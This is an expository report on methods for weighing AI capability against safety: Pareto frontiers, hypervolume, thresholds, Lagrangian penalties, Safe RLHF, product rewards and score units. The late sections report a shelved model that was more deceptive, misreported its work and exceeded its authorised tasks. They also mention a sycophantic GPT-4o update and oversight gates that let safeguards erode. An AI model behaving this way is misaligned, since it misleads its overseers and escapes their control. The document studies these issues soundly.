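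Dents matter most when choosing from a short list of finished systems, because their scores needn't follow a smooth curve. Suppose three candidates have scores drawn at random from a square, and none dominates another. By symmetry, the middle one falls below the line between the other two half the time. A developer choosing among several checkpoints can easily encounter a case like C, but the medical assistants' developers couldn't, because each of their decisions was between two options.

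### Measuring an outward shift

Developers can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the frontier itself. Progress then means shifting the frontier outward with a new system that no other system dominates and that either dominates a system on the old frontier or fills a gap between two of them. For instance, a candidate with gains of (5, 8) would dominate C and move that part of the frontier outward, while A, B and D would stay on it.

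Hypervolume measures the shift. With two measures, it is the area of all the points that at least one candidate matches or beats on both measures, bounded below by a chosen reference point. Lu and colleagues define it as a volume so that it also covers three or more measures. A candidate's contribution is the amount by which the volume would shrink without it.

The reference point for the five candidates is the baseline, (0, 0). B covers a rectangle of 7 × 6 = 42. C adds a strip 4 wide and 1 high, and D adds another 1 wide and 3 high, for a total area of 42 + 4 + 3 = 49. Removing C would reduce the total by only 3, because D also covers 1 of the 4 units in C's strip.

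| Candidate | Contribution with reference point (0, 0) | Contribution with reference point (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 18 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Total hypervolume | 49 | 174 |

The choice of reference point changes how much the extreme options contribute. A has the largest capability gain but contributes nothing when the reference point is the baseline, because its safety gain is zero. Moving the reference point to (−5, −5) makes A and D the two largest contributors, while the contributions of B and C stay the same. Lu and colleagues' definition requires a reference point that is no better than any candidate on any measure, but many points meet that requirement.

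(The contributions don't add up to the total, because several candidates share most of the area. They also depend on what else is in the set. If the evaluator deleted E from the list, B's contribution would rise from 8 to 18.)

Hypervolume is also a single score, so it has trade-offs too. Adding a candidate at either (5, 8) or (8, 5) raises it by 5, although the first suits people who care more about safety and the second people who care more about capability. Hypervolume can also understate an important change. In Yu and colleagues' SecRepoBench run, the starting harness had a hypervolume of 0.321, which rose to 0.528 in the first generation and 0.537 in the last. The final increase was only 0.009, but it replaced two harnesses with one that has the functionality of one and the security of the other. Before that, a developer choosing between the two had to give up 13 points of functionality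 to gain 7 of security.

Mukherjee and Tanjim search with a weighted sum and compare the results by hypervolume. They ran the search separately in each domain, such as mathematics, SQL or safety for particular users, using 50 examples to guide it and 50 more for testing. Across accuracy, safety and token use, their system had a hypervolume of 0.481, the highest of 15 variants. The earlier optimizer for accuracy alone had 0.362 and contributed no volume that the other variants didn't already cover.

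They also compared their main system, which used the joint reward throughout, with a staged version that improved accuracy first and then cut tokens. The joint version had a higher average score (0.611 against 0.584) and used 95 fewer tokens per example. They explain that the staged version had settled the structure of its code before it began to save tokens. So a weighted sum can guide a search well, even if the team then judges the results by their Pareto frontier. It may help that the agent proposing changes saw accuracy, safety and tokens separately for each example, while the sum was used only to rank its proposals.

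Hypervolume can also guide training. In one of Lu and colleagues' methods, the developer fixes the weights, and the algorithm multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint adds more volume to the frontier found so far. With REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm, and half the weight on accuracy, average accuracy along the frontier rose from 0.789 to 0.805, clarity rose from 0.977 to 0.988, and answers became slightly shorter. With equal weights, accuracy and clarity fell. The factors were larger in that run, and Lu and colleagues suspect that they made the updates too aggressive.

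### Measuring distance from the ideal point

A score can also be designed to reach candidates in dents. The ideal point combines the best capability gain and the best safety gain on offer, here (10, 10), although no candidate achieves both. The weighted Chebyshev distance is the larger of a candidate's two weighted shortfalls from that point:

max((1 − w)(10 − c), w(10 − s))

The candidate with the smallest distance wins. C falls short by 6 on capability and 3 on safety, so at w = 0.7 its weighted shortfalls are 1.8 and 2.1, and its distance is 2.1.

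| w | A | B | C | D | E | Smallest distance | Highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 3.2 | A | A |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | B | B |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | C | D |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.0 | D | D |

C wins for any w between 0.6 and 0.75. Points at the same Chebyshev distance form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent in the frontier. A weight of 6/(6 + 3) = 2/3 makes C's two weighted shortfalls equal. With that weight, any candidate with a smaller distance would have a smaller shortfall on both measures, so it would dominate C, and no candidate does. The same method works for every candidate on the frontier.

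However, only the larger weighted shortfall counts, so improving the other measure may not change the score. At w = 0.7, a candidate with gains of (3, 7) would tie with C even though C dominates it, so the evaluator would need a rule for breaking ties.

Adding a candidate can also move the ideal point and change which candidate is best. Suppose a sixth candidate has gains of (14, 0), which makes the ideal point (14, 10). At w = 0.7, the best choice changes from C to B, because B's distance is now 2.8 and C's is 3.0. The sixth candidate's distance is much larger, at 7.0. With a weighted sum, adding a losing candidate never changes the order of the others.

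Yu and colleagues use Chebyshev distances to run several searches side by side. Each search has its own weight and keeps the best harness found for that weight. A new harness can also replace those kept at nearby weights. They compared this with a weighted sum, keeping the rest of the method the same. Chebyshev distances produced code that was both functional and secure on 76.7 percent of the 30 SecRepoBench tasks, compared with 70.0 percent for the sum, a difference of two tasks.

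The Chebyshev harness scored higher than the weighted-sum harness on functionality (76.7 against 70.0) and security (93.3 against 73.3). It would also have had the higher weighted sum, so the two searches must have found different harnesses. Yu and colleagues argue that a Chebyshev score keeps directing the search toward whichever measure lags most, while a sum lets it take whichever gain is easiest. The Chebyshev score doesn't account for the whole result, though, because the search reached only 63.3 percent without two other parts of their method.

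Gu and colleagues also start from an ideal point, but use it to select training data. They point out that two responses can have the same weighted total but reflect very different preferences, as C and D do in the example at w = 0.5. For each set of weights, they draw a ray from the best available rewards towards a compromise, and fine-tune a model on high-quality responses near the ray. They report better results than five other methods on two alignment tasks. Since they also train on a small set of responses close to the frontier, the ray may not explain all of the improvement.

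### Finding the frontier from noisy scores

Measurement error can put a dominated candidate on the frontier. E trails B by one point on both measures. Suppose the measured difference on each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. E will then appear to beat B on at least one measure about 29 percent of the time. If it trailed by one point on ten measures instead of two, that would happen about 82 percent of the time.

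*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) studies how to find the frontier reliably when each measurement is expensive. The measurements come from an arena, where a person sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The objectives are kinds of task, such as code, mathematics and following instructions, and do not include safety.

For each objective, the method estimates a model's average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Ranking models by this chance gives the same order as ranking them by their underlying quality on that objective, so the frontier is the same. In each round, the method classifies any model that is clearly on or off the frontier and stops collecting comparisons centred on it. The remaining comparisons go to the models still in doubt.

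If people's choices follow a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the method finds the correct frontier with at least a chosen probability. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models times the number of objectives, and with the inverse square of the smallest gap that matters, so halving that gap requires about four times as many comparisons.

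They tested it on logged votes from three arenas, with 100 trials on each and a permitted error rate of 5 percent. In every trial, their method and three alternatives that spread comparisons evenly found the same frontier as the one calculated from the full logs after removing ties. The alternatives needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many comparisons as theirs. The trials don't test whether the logs reflect what people in general prefer.

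### When almost everything is on the frontier

Adding objectives makes it rarer for one model to dominate another. If 20 models have unrelated scores, an average of 3.6 are undominated on two tests, 14.2 on five and 19.7 on ten. With ten tests, the frontier therefore excludes almost no models.

Real models' scores are often correlated, since a model that is good at code tends to be good at mathematics too. The next table compares the sizes of the frontiers in Shan and colleagues' data with the average size they would have if the scores were independent.

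| Arena data | Models | Objectives | Models on the frontier | Average if scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-140K | 35 | 5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Search-Arena-24K | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| VisionArena-Battle | 12 | 8 | 3 | 11.6 |

In two of the three arenas, the frontier ruled out most of the models, even with five or more objectives. It did so although Shan and colleagues use a lenient rule, which removes a model only if another is strictly better on every objective. But all of their objectives measure how well models perform tasks. Safety scores may be less closely related to capability, or may fall as it rises, in which case the frontier would rule out fewer models.

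Even a short frontier doesn't determine which candidate to choose. An added candidate with a capability gain of 10.1 and a safety loss of 50 would be on the frontier, because no other candidate has as much capability. Ruling it out requires something the frontier doesn't include, either a minimum level of safety or some view of how much safety is worth.

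## When should safety be a threshold or a multiplier instead of a term in a sum?

At the end of the previous section, a candidate with a capability gain of 10.1 and a safety loss of 50 was still on the frontier. A weighted sum with w = 0.9 rejects it, because a point of safety is then worth nine points of capability and the sum is about −44. But if its capability gain were 550 and its safety loss were still 50, the sum would be 10, which beats D's 9.1.

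In a weighted sum, a large enough capability gain can offset a safety loss, which is called compensation. Raising the safety weight w increases the gain required, but compensation remains possible at any weight below 1. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a high score on one measure can hide a critical violation on another. It calls for strict rankings or constraints where some priority should never give way, and accepts ordinary training for routine requests.

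Most capability tests have a top score, which limits how much safety loss a capability gain can offset. If capability can rise by at most 40 points, then at an exchange rate of nine capability points per safety point, no gain can make up for a safety loss of more than 40/9, or about 4.4 points. A heavy weight on safety therefore acts as a rough safety limit when the capability test has a top score, though capability gains can still offset smaller losses and the limit changes with the weight.

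### Requiring a minimum level of safety

A threshold rule rejects every candidate below a minimum safety gain and picks the most capable of the rest. With a minimum of 7, only C and D qualify, and the rule picks C because its capability gain is 4 and D's is 1. A weighted sum misses C at every weight. A threshold rule can select any candidate on the frontier if the minimum is set to that candidate's own safety gain, because any more capable candidate that also qualified would dominate it, and no candidate on the frontier is dominated.

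People usually object that the minimum is arbitrary and makes small differences near it decisive. Raising it from 7 to 7.1 changes the choice from C to D and loses 3 points of capability. A candidate with a safety gain of 6.99 would lose to C however capable it was. Above the minimum, extra safety doesn't affect the ranking, so a candidate that gains 4.1 in capability and 7 in safety beats one that gains 4 in capability and 30 in safety.

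The cliff at a threshold is a bigger problem when the scores are noisy. Suppose the error in the measured safety gain is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. B, whose true gain is 6, would pass a minimum of 7 about 16 percent of the time, and a developer who tests five different candidates like B would have a 58 percent chance that at least one passes. Raising the minimum measured gain to about 8.6 would limit the chance of passing to at most 5 percent for anything whose true gain is 7 or less. But C would then fail 95 percent of the time, and D would fail about 9 percent of the time.

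Strict priority for safety goes further by ranking candidates on safety alone and using capability only to break ties, so it picks D. It would replace D with a candidate that had a safety gain of 10.1 and a capability loss of 50, giving up 51 points of capability for 0.1 points of safety. A weighted sum would do this only with a safety weight above 0.998.

A rule that puts safety first but treats small differences in safety as ties can rank candidates in a cycle. Suppose X, Y and Z have capability gains of 3, 2 and 1 and safety gains of 0, 1 and 2, and capability decides unless the safety gains differ by at least 1.5. Then X beats Y and Y beats Z on capability, but Z beats X on safety. A fixed minimum for safety doesn't have this problem, because each candidate is compared with the same threshold.

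### How a threshold turns back into a weight

A developer can't apply a threshold by listing candidates if the candidates are all the models that training might produce. The standard method is to add a price for falling short. To maximize c while keeping s at or above a minimum t, maximize

c + λ(s − t)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. Since t is a constant, this ranks candidates exactly as a weighted sum with an exchange rate of λ does, and the equivalent weight is λ/(1 + λ). The difference is that nobody chooses λ directly. It rises while the best candidate falls short of the minimum and falls while the best candidate exceeds it.

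On the quarter-circle frontier c² + s² = 100, a minimum safety gain of 8 leaves a capability gain of 6. The frontier's steepness there is 8/6, so the multiplier settles at 1.33. A developer who had fixed w at 0.57 from the start would have reached the same point.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give conditions under which the two forms agree for language models. The problem must be concave, meaning roughly that mixing two policies never does worse than the average of the two, and at least one policy must keep expected harm strictly below the safety limit. At the right multiplier, expected harm then equals the limit, unless the model already meets the limit without a penalty. They call the multiplier a shadow price for harm.

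The method leaves the model unchanged and uses λ, the weight on harm, to choose among its responses. Expected harm never rises as λ rises (a form of the earlier monotonicity result), so a binary search on a small set of calibration prompts can find the right λ. For each new prompt, the system samples several responses and returns the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm. The calculation is exact for the ideal policy over whole responses, but only a heuristic for methods that steer the model one token at a time. The chosen λ may also be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

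The equivalence fails for the five candidates. With a minimum of 7, the threshold rule selects C. But B has the highest weighted sum when λ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and D has the highest when λ is above 1.5. Suppose λ starts at 1.05 and moves by a tenth of the shortfall or excess at each step. B falls short by 1, so λ rises by 0.1 per step until it passes 1.5. D then exceeds the minimum by 3, so λ drops by 0.3, and B is best again for the next three steps. The cycle repeats forever and never selects C. Over each cycle, the average safety gain is 7, which meets the minimum, and the average capability gain is 5.5, which is better than C's 4. But B is in use three-quarters of the time, and it doesn't meet the minimum.

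Even when a threshold and a weight give the same point today, they give different points as methods improve. Suppose better methods double the radius of the quarter circle to 20. With the same weight of 0.57, the best point moves from (6, 8) to (12, 16). With the same threshold, safety stays at 8 and capability rises from 6 to 18.3, which is the result a weight of only 0.30 would give. A developer who wants safety to keep pace with capability has to keep raising the threshold.

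### Fixed weights against an adaptive multiplier

The best-known use of a multiplier in language-model training is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and for harm. They agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. One model then learned to predict helpfulness (the reward), and another learned to predict harm (the cost), where a cost above zero means the response is harmful.

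Training maximized the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus an adjustable margin, at or below zero. The team would have preferred a limit on every response but considered that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Limiting only the average lets low-cost responses offset high-cost ones. For example, 99 responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 have an average cost of −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero.

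Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights, maximizing reward − ν × cost with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the starting model, Alpaca-7B, on helpfulness and on harmlessness. At 0.01 and 0.5, and at 5 and above, training improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Dai and colleagues report that both improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

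This is decent evidence that an adaptive multiplier is easier to use than guessing a weight, but it doesn't show that no fixed weight would work. If the problem met the conditions above and training found the best model each time, fixing ν at the multiplier's final value would give the same result. They may not have tried the best weight, or the benefit may come from changing the penalty during training. In their runs, the multiplier shrank once the model met the limit, so training stopped pushing for more harmlessness than the limit required.

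After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca-7B. The multiplier can't account for all of the improvement, because the rounds also included new preference data and, from the second round on, prompts from researchers who attacked the model.

### Fixed penalties and held-out tests

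Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise the adaptive multiplier for the behaviour that the five candidates show. It satisfies the limit only on average over the course of training, and nobody can release an average of all the versions of a large model. They also say that the changing multiplier makes training unstable. Their alternative is a fixed penalty that applies only to violations:

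average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

where d is the limit. The penalty has a kink at the limit, so it can reach places that a weighted sum can't. For the five candidates, the equivalent score is c − λ × max(7 − s, 0). C has no shortfall and scores 4 at any λ. B is one point short and scores 7 − λ, so C overtakes it once λ is above 3 and stays ahead from then on.

Pandit and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model can exceed the limit. If the model exceeds it by v, its reward minus λv must be at least the reward of the best model that respects the limit, or training would have produced that one. So v can't be more than R/λ, where R is the largest possible difference in reward between two models. Halving this bound requires doubling the penalty λ. Pandit and colleagues use the largest absolute reward for R, which is right if rewards are never negative, but otherwise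 the difference can be twice as large. In their experiments, they use a moderate λ without calculating the bound. The limit also still applies to average harm, not to each response.

A threshold also works only if the score it is applied to is accurate. Pandit and colleagues argue that ranking responses against each other is a poor way to learn where harm begins, because a harmless response can receive an unsafe score for being slightly worse than another harmless one. They trained their own cost model on labels of safe or unsafe instead. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the assistant says to call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model gives this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs gives it 0.05. Human evaluators preferred their system in about 60 percent of comparisons, but it changed both the cost model and the penalty,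 so that figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

With limited data, a model may meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets aside some prompts for a final test. The method trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic requirement that the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation stay within the limit. It then uses the held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on average harm. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Under the paper's statistical assumptions, the chance of returning a model whose average harm is over the limit is at most a level the user chooses.

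The method was allowed to return an unsafe model up to 10 percent of the time, and it returned none in 30 trials. The true rate could still be as high as about 9.5 percent, so this result only just supports the guarantee. In a separate comparison, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with five limits on average cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, though this was a single trial. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but people trying to get around the safeguards will look for prompts that don't. It also assumes that the cost model judges harm correctly.

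### Gates for agents that modify themselves

A self-modifying agent needs a rule for which changes to accept. Mukherjee and Tanjim's loop accepted a new harness if it raised a weighted sum, so better accuracy could offset worse safety. Other systems reject a change that causes certain losses, regardless of its gains.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. When the agent fails at something, it writes itself a new rule of behaviour, and a separate program that the agent can't edit decides whether the rule stays. When possible, the program replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where some scores were previously good. The rule has to raise the target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, on at least one failure. The program rejects the rule if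 any measured score drops by 0.05 or more in any replayed session, however large the improvement.

Over 16 runs with four models, the gate rejected 383 proposed rules based on replays. Of these, 211 (55 percent) improved the failing case that prompted them but made a protected case worse. A gate that checked only the target failure would have accepted all 211. A weighted sum would have accepted some of them, depending on the sizes of the gains and losses. Some rejections may be due to noise, since agents behave differently from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often repeating a replay would produce the same result.

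The scores measured how reliably the agent completed tasks, not whether it behaved ethically or safely, although safety signals could go through the same gate. Agents with the gate and its self-repair system completed more tasks than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences could be distinguished from statistical noise.

A gate that protects every score also makes the outcome depend on the order in which changes are proposed. If the gate allows no losses, it accepts only a candidate that dominates the current one. In the running example, an agent at E could move to B, but an agent that reached A first would stay there, because B, C and D are all less capable than A.

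Allowing small losses gives the agent more freedom, but the losses can add up. Ten changes that each lower a score by 0.04 would all pass a tolerance of 0.05, yet together they could lower it by 0.4. Tayebati and colleagues therefore also replay all their past cases under all the accepted rules together. Even then, a gate protects only what its tests measure. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) finds that gates can let overlapping safeguards gradually disappear, because removing one barely changes the score while others still work.

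### Release decisions at OpenAI

Frontier developers' published frameworks generally set thresholds on dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards but isn't ruled out. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this meant the model could, with suitable tools and access, find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human help.

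A rule of this type makes the minimum for safety depend on capability. For example, if the five candidates had to gain at least as much safety as capability, A, B and E would fail and C would be the most capable candidate left. Real frameworks compare dangerous capabilities with particular safeguards and leave much of the assessment to judgement, so they don't reduce to a formula like this.

OpenAI's decision about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was closer to applying a minimum standard for behaviour. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said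 it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement did not make up for the failures, which is how a threshold works. The improvement and the failures may also be hard to separate, since a model that persists through obstacles may be more inclined to exceed its permissions.

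The press reports don't establish that OpenAI applied a fixed threshold. They give no scores or pass mark, and Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. A large enough gain in capability might have changed the decision, or the company might have judged the behaviour unacceptable at any level of capability. When a model fails, outsiders can't tell whether the developer used a strict threshold or gave safety a heavy weight. Either way, the outcome was the reverse of April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings.

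### Multiplying the scores

Geometric aggregation multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

c^(1−w) × s^w

For weights strictly between 0 and 1, a zero on either score makes the product zero, however high the other score is. Candidate A has a safety gain of 0, so it loses at every such weight, although it wins the weighted sum for any w below 1/3.

| Rule | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
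|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w below 1/3 | w from 1/3 to 0.6 | never | w above 0.6 |
| Minimum safety gain | 0 or less | above 0, up to 6 | above 6, up to 7 | above 7, up to 10 |
| Penalty λ per point of safety below 7 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 3 | λ above 3 | never |
| Product | only at w = 0 | w above 0, up to 0.784 | w from 0.784 to 0.795 | w above 0.795 |

C wins the product only in a very narrow range. At w = 0.79, it scores 6.22, B scores 6.20 and D scores 6.17. The range is narrow because the logarithm of the product, (1 − w) log c + w log s, is a weighted sum of the logged scores, so the product can't select a candidate that is still in a dent after both axes are logged. Logging removes only shallow dents. Between candidates at (10, 1) and (1, 10), a weighted sum can select a compromise with equal gains only if each gain is at least 5.5. The product needs each gain to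 be at least 3.16, so it could select (4, 4) but not (3, 3).

When both gains are above zero, a product still lets capability make up for safety, but it takes more capability to do so as the safety gain shrinks. For small changes, one point of safety is worth w/(1 − w) × c/s points of capability. With w = 0.5, that is about 1.2 points at B, and 100 points for a candidate with a capability gain of 10 and a safety gain of 0.1. Even so, a candidate with a safety gain of 1 and a capability gain of 50 would beat B, by 50 to 42 before taking the square root, so someone who would never accept that trade needs a threshold.

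Maximising a product also gives a compromise in cases where a weighted sum jumps between extremes. On the straight frontier c = 10 − s, the option with the highest sum switches from all capability to all safety as w passes 0.5. The product is highest at s = 10w, so weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give safety gains of 4, 5 and 6. More generally, if both weights are positive, the available options form a convex set and at least one option has positive gains on both scores, the product has a single best point, which moves continuously with the weight. A short list of finished systems isn't convex, so the choice still jumps. Raising w from 0.78 to 0.80 moves it from B past C to D.

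The formula breaks down when gains are negative. A candidate that loses 3 points on both scores has a product of 9 before the square root, which beats the 4 of a candidate that gains 2 on both. If only safety falls, a bigger capability gain makes the product more negative, and with most fractional exponents the result isn't a real number at all. Evaluators therefore have to multiply levels, measured from a zero that really means worthless or unacceptable, and the next section looks at how that choice affects the result. (A product also arises as an expected value, when safety is the probability that a capable system does good and not harm.)

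### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a score that uses safety as a multiplier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI developed to replace training that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. The o3 model, trained the older way, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the request was neutrally worded, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The new method judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent.

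For each response to a safety-related prompt, one model gives a safety score s and another gives a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is exactly

r = h × s

A response that fully complies with the content policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline violation of low severity gets a value in between. A response can be helpful by answering the question or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

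Three invented responses to a dangerous request show how multiplying the scores differs from adding them. A full answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Adding the scores with weights of 0.5 each gives 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8, so the harmful answer scores nearly as high as the bare refusal. Multiplying them gives 0, 0.1 and 0.6, which keeps the refusal with alternatives in first place but gives the harmful answer no credit.

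The veto applies only to clear violations within a single response. A response with h = 1 and s = 0.6 still earns more than one with h = 0.5 and s = 1, so helpfulness can offset a borderline violation. Reinforcement learning also maximizes the average reward. If a risky style of answer has h = 1 and graders rate it fully safe 70 percent of the time and a severe violation 30 percent of the time, it averages 0.7 and beats a safe alternative that always earns 0.6. A catastrophic answer also scores no lower than a useless one, because the lowest reward is zero.

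Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment, they compared a model trained with safe-completions to a similar model trained to refuse. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. They also report that its failures were less severe and its answers more helpful. The experiment supports the whole method over refusal training, but it doesn't test whether multiplying helpfulness and safety scores works better than adding them. In the evaluation, they labelled each response safe or unsafe and averaged helpfulness over the safe ones only, which is a threshold rule.

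### Combining a minimum with a score

Multipliers, penalties and products are better suited to training than a plain threshold because they give partial credit for getting safer. When every candidate fails, a plain threshold gives an optimizer no way to rank them by how close they are to passing. Partial credit is less useful at release, when the developer can decline to release anything. A threshold allows every candidate to be rejected, whereas a weighted sum always selects one unless someone also sets a lowest acceptable total.

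A developer can also set a minimum first, then rank the options that pass by a weighted sum. With a minimum safety gain of 7, C and D remain, and C wins if w is below 0.5 while D wins if it is above. This keeps a firm limit on the worst outcomes but still rewards safety above the minimum, so gains of (4, 30) would now beat gains of (4.1, 7) at any w above about 0.004. The minimum matters most for harms that no capability gain could justify, such as serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. A weight is more reasonable for failures that people already trade against usefulness, such as an occasional unnecessary refusal or a missing caveat.

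## Do the weights mean anything if the units are arbitrary?

The worked example gives every gain in points but doesn't define a point. If the makers of the safety test reported results on a 20-point scale instead of a 10-point one, every safety gain would double.

| Candidate | Capability gain | Old safety gain | New safety gain | Old sum at w = 0.5 | New sum at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
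| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 12 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 14 | 5.5 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 8 |

D now beats B by 10.5 to 9.5, although no candidate has become safer or more capable. The weight is still 0.5, so one safety point still counts as much as one capability point. But a new safety point is only half an old one, so an old safety point now counts as much as two capability points. To keep the old ranking, the evaluator has to lower w to 1/3, so that a new safety point counts as much as half a capability point.

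### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory classifies scales by which changes to the scores preserve their information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so someone who grades models as low, medium and high risk could code the grades as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 2, 10, and neither coding is more correct.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the unit and the zero are both arbitrary, so every score x can be replaced with ax + b, for any positive a. Differences can still be compared. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15 °C, in Fahrenheit as well as Celsius. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as mass or time, has a true zero, so only its unit is arbitrary.

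A comparison is meaningful if it stays true under every legitimate re-expression of the scores. "B has a higher weighted sum than D at w = 0.5" isn't meaningful if the unit of the safety score can change independently of the capability unit. "B dominates E" is meaningful even on ordinal scales, because it uses only the order on each measure. "B is best as long as a point on the original safety scale is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 capability points" is also meaningful, because it specifies the units. In terms of w, that range runs from 1/3 to 0.6, but it becomes 0.2 to 0.43 if every safety score is doubled, so an evaluator who reports only the range of w should also say which scale it applies to.

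Percentages are arbitrary units too, even though every test runs from 0 to 100, because the choice of questions sets the size of a percentage point. Suppose two models get 60 and 80 of 100 questions right. If the test's makers add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 80 and 90 percent. This halves the gap between the models, as a change of unit would.

### A weight isn't a measure of importance

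People usually set weights by importance, giving safety a bigger number because it matters more. Composite indicators combine several statistics into one number, as rankings of countries and universities do. In *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, Munda and Nardo (2005) show that weights in a sum can't represent importance, because the ratio of two weights is always an exchange rate, meaning how much of one quantity makes up for the loss of a unit of the other.

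That ratio depends on the units. In their example, one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. If the index switches to GDP per head, the same trade might be one percentage point for 100 euros. The ratio of the weights then falls from 100 million to 100, even though nobody values species any differently.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, look at how much each component actually influences an index. They measure influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. In an invented case, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints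 1/63 for each of those two, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

Weight and influence also differ in real indices. In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher-student ratio had 20 percent of the weight but only about 9 percent of the influence. The four components of the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11 to 33 percent but were about equally influential because they were strongly correlated.

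Negative correlations are more relevant here, since capability and safety often conflict. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weight to two of its parts, sustainable use of resources and a sustainable world. Holding the first constant would have removed about two-thirds of the index's variance, and holding the second constant less than a tenth. With only two measures, a negative correlation can make the total tend to fall as one of them rises. If capability and safety have equal variances and a correlation of −0.8, and capability has 40 percent of the weight, then capability has a correlation of about −0.22 with the total, so more capable candidates would tend to get lower totals even though capability has a positive weight.

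None of this makes the dean's weights wrong. If every candidate were equally safe, safety would rightly have no influence on the ranking, however much the evaluator cared about it. A measure's influence depends on which candidates are being compared, while the exchange rate describes which trades between capability and safety the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator adjusts the weights until both measures have equal influence, the amount of capability a safety point is worth will depend on which candidates are in the group.

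### Rescaling to the range of the candidates

A common remedy is to put both measures on the same scale before adding them. Min-max normalisation gives the lowest candidate 0 and the highest 1 on each measure, and places the others in proportion. In the example, capability gains run from 1 to 10 and safety gains from 0 to 10. B becomes (0.67, 0.6) and D becomes (0, 1), so with equal weights B scores 0.63 and D scores 0.50. Doubling all the safety gains no longer changes the result, because their range doubles too.

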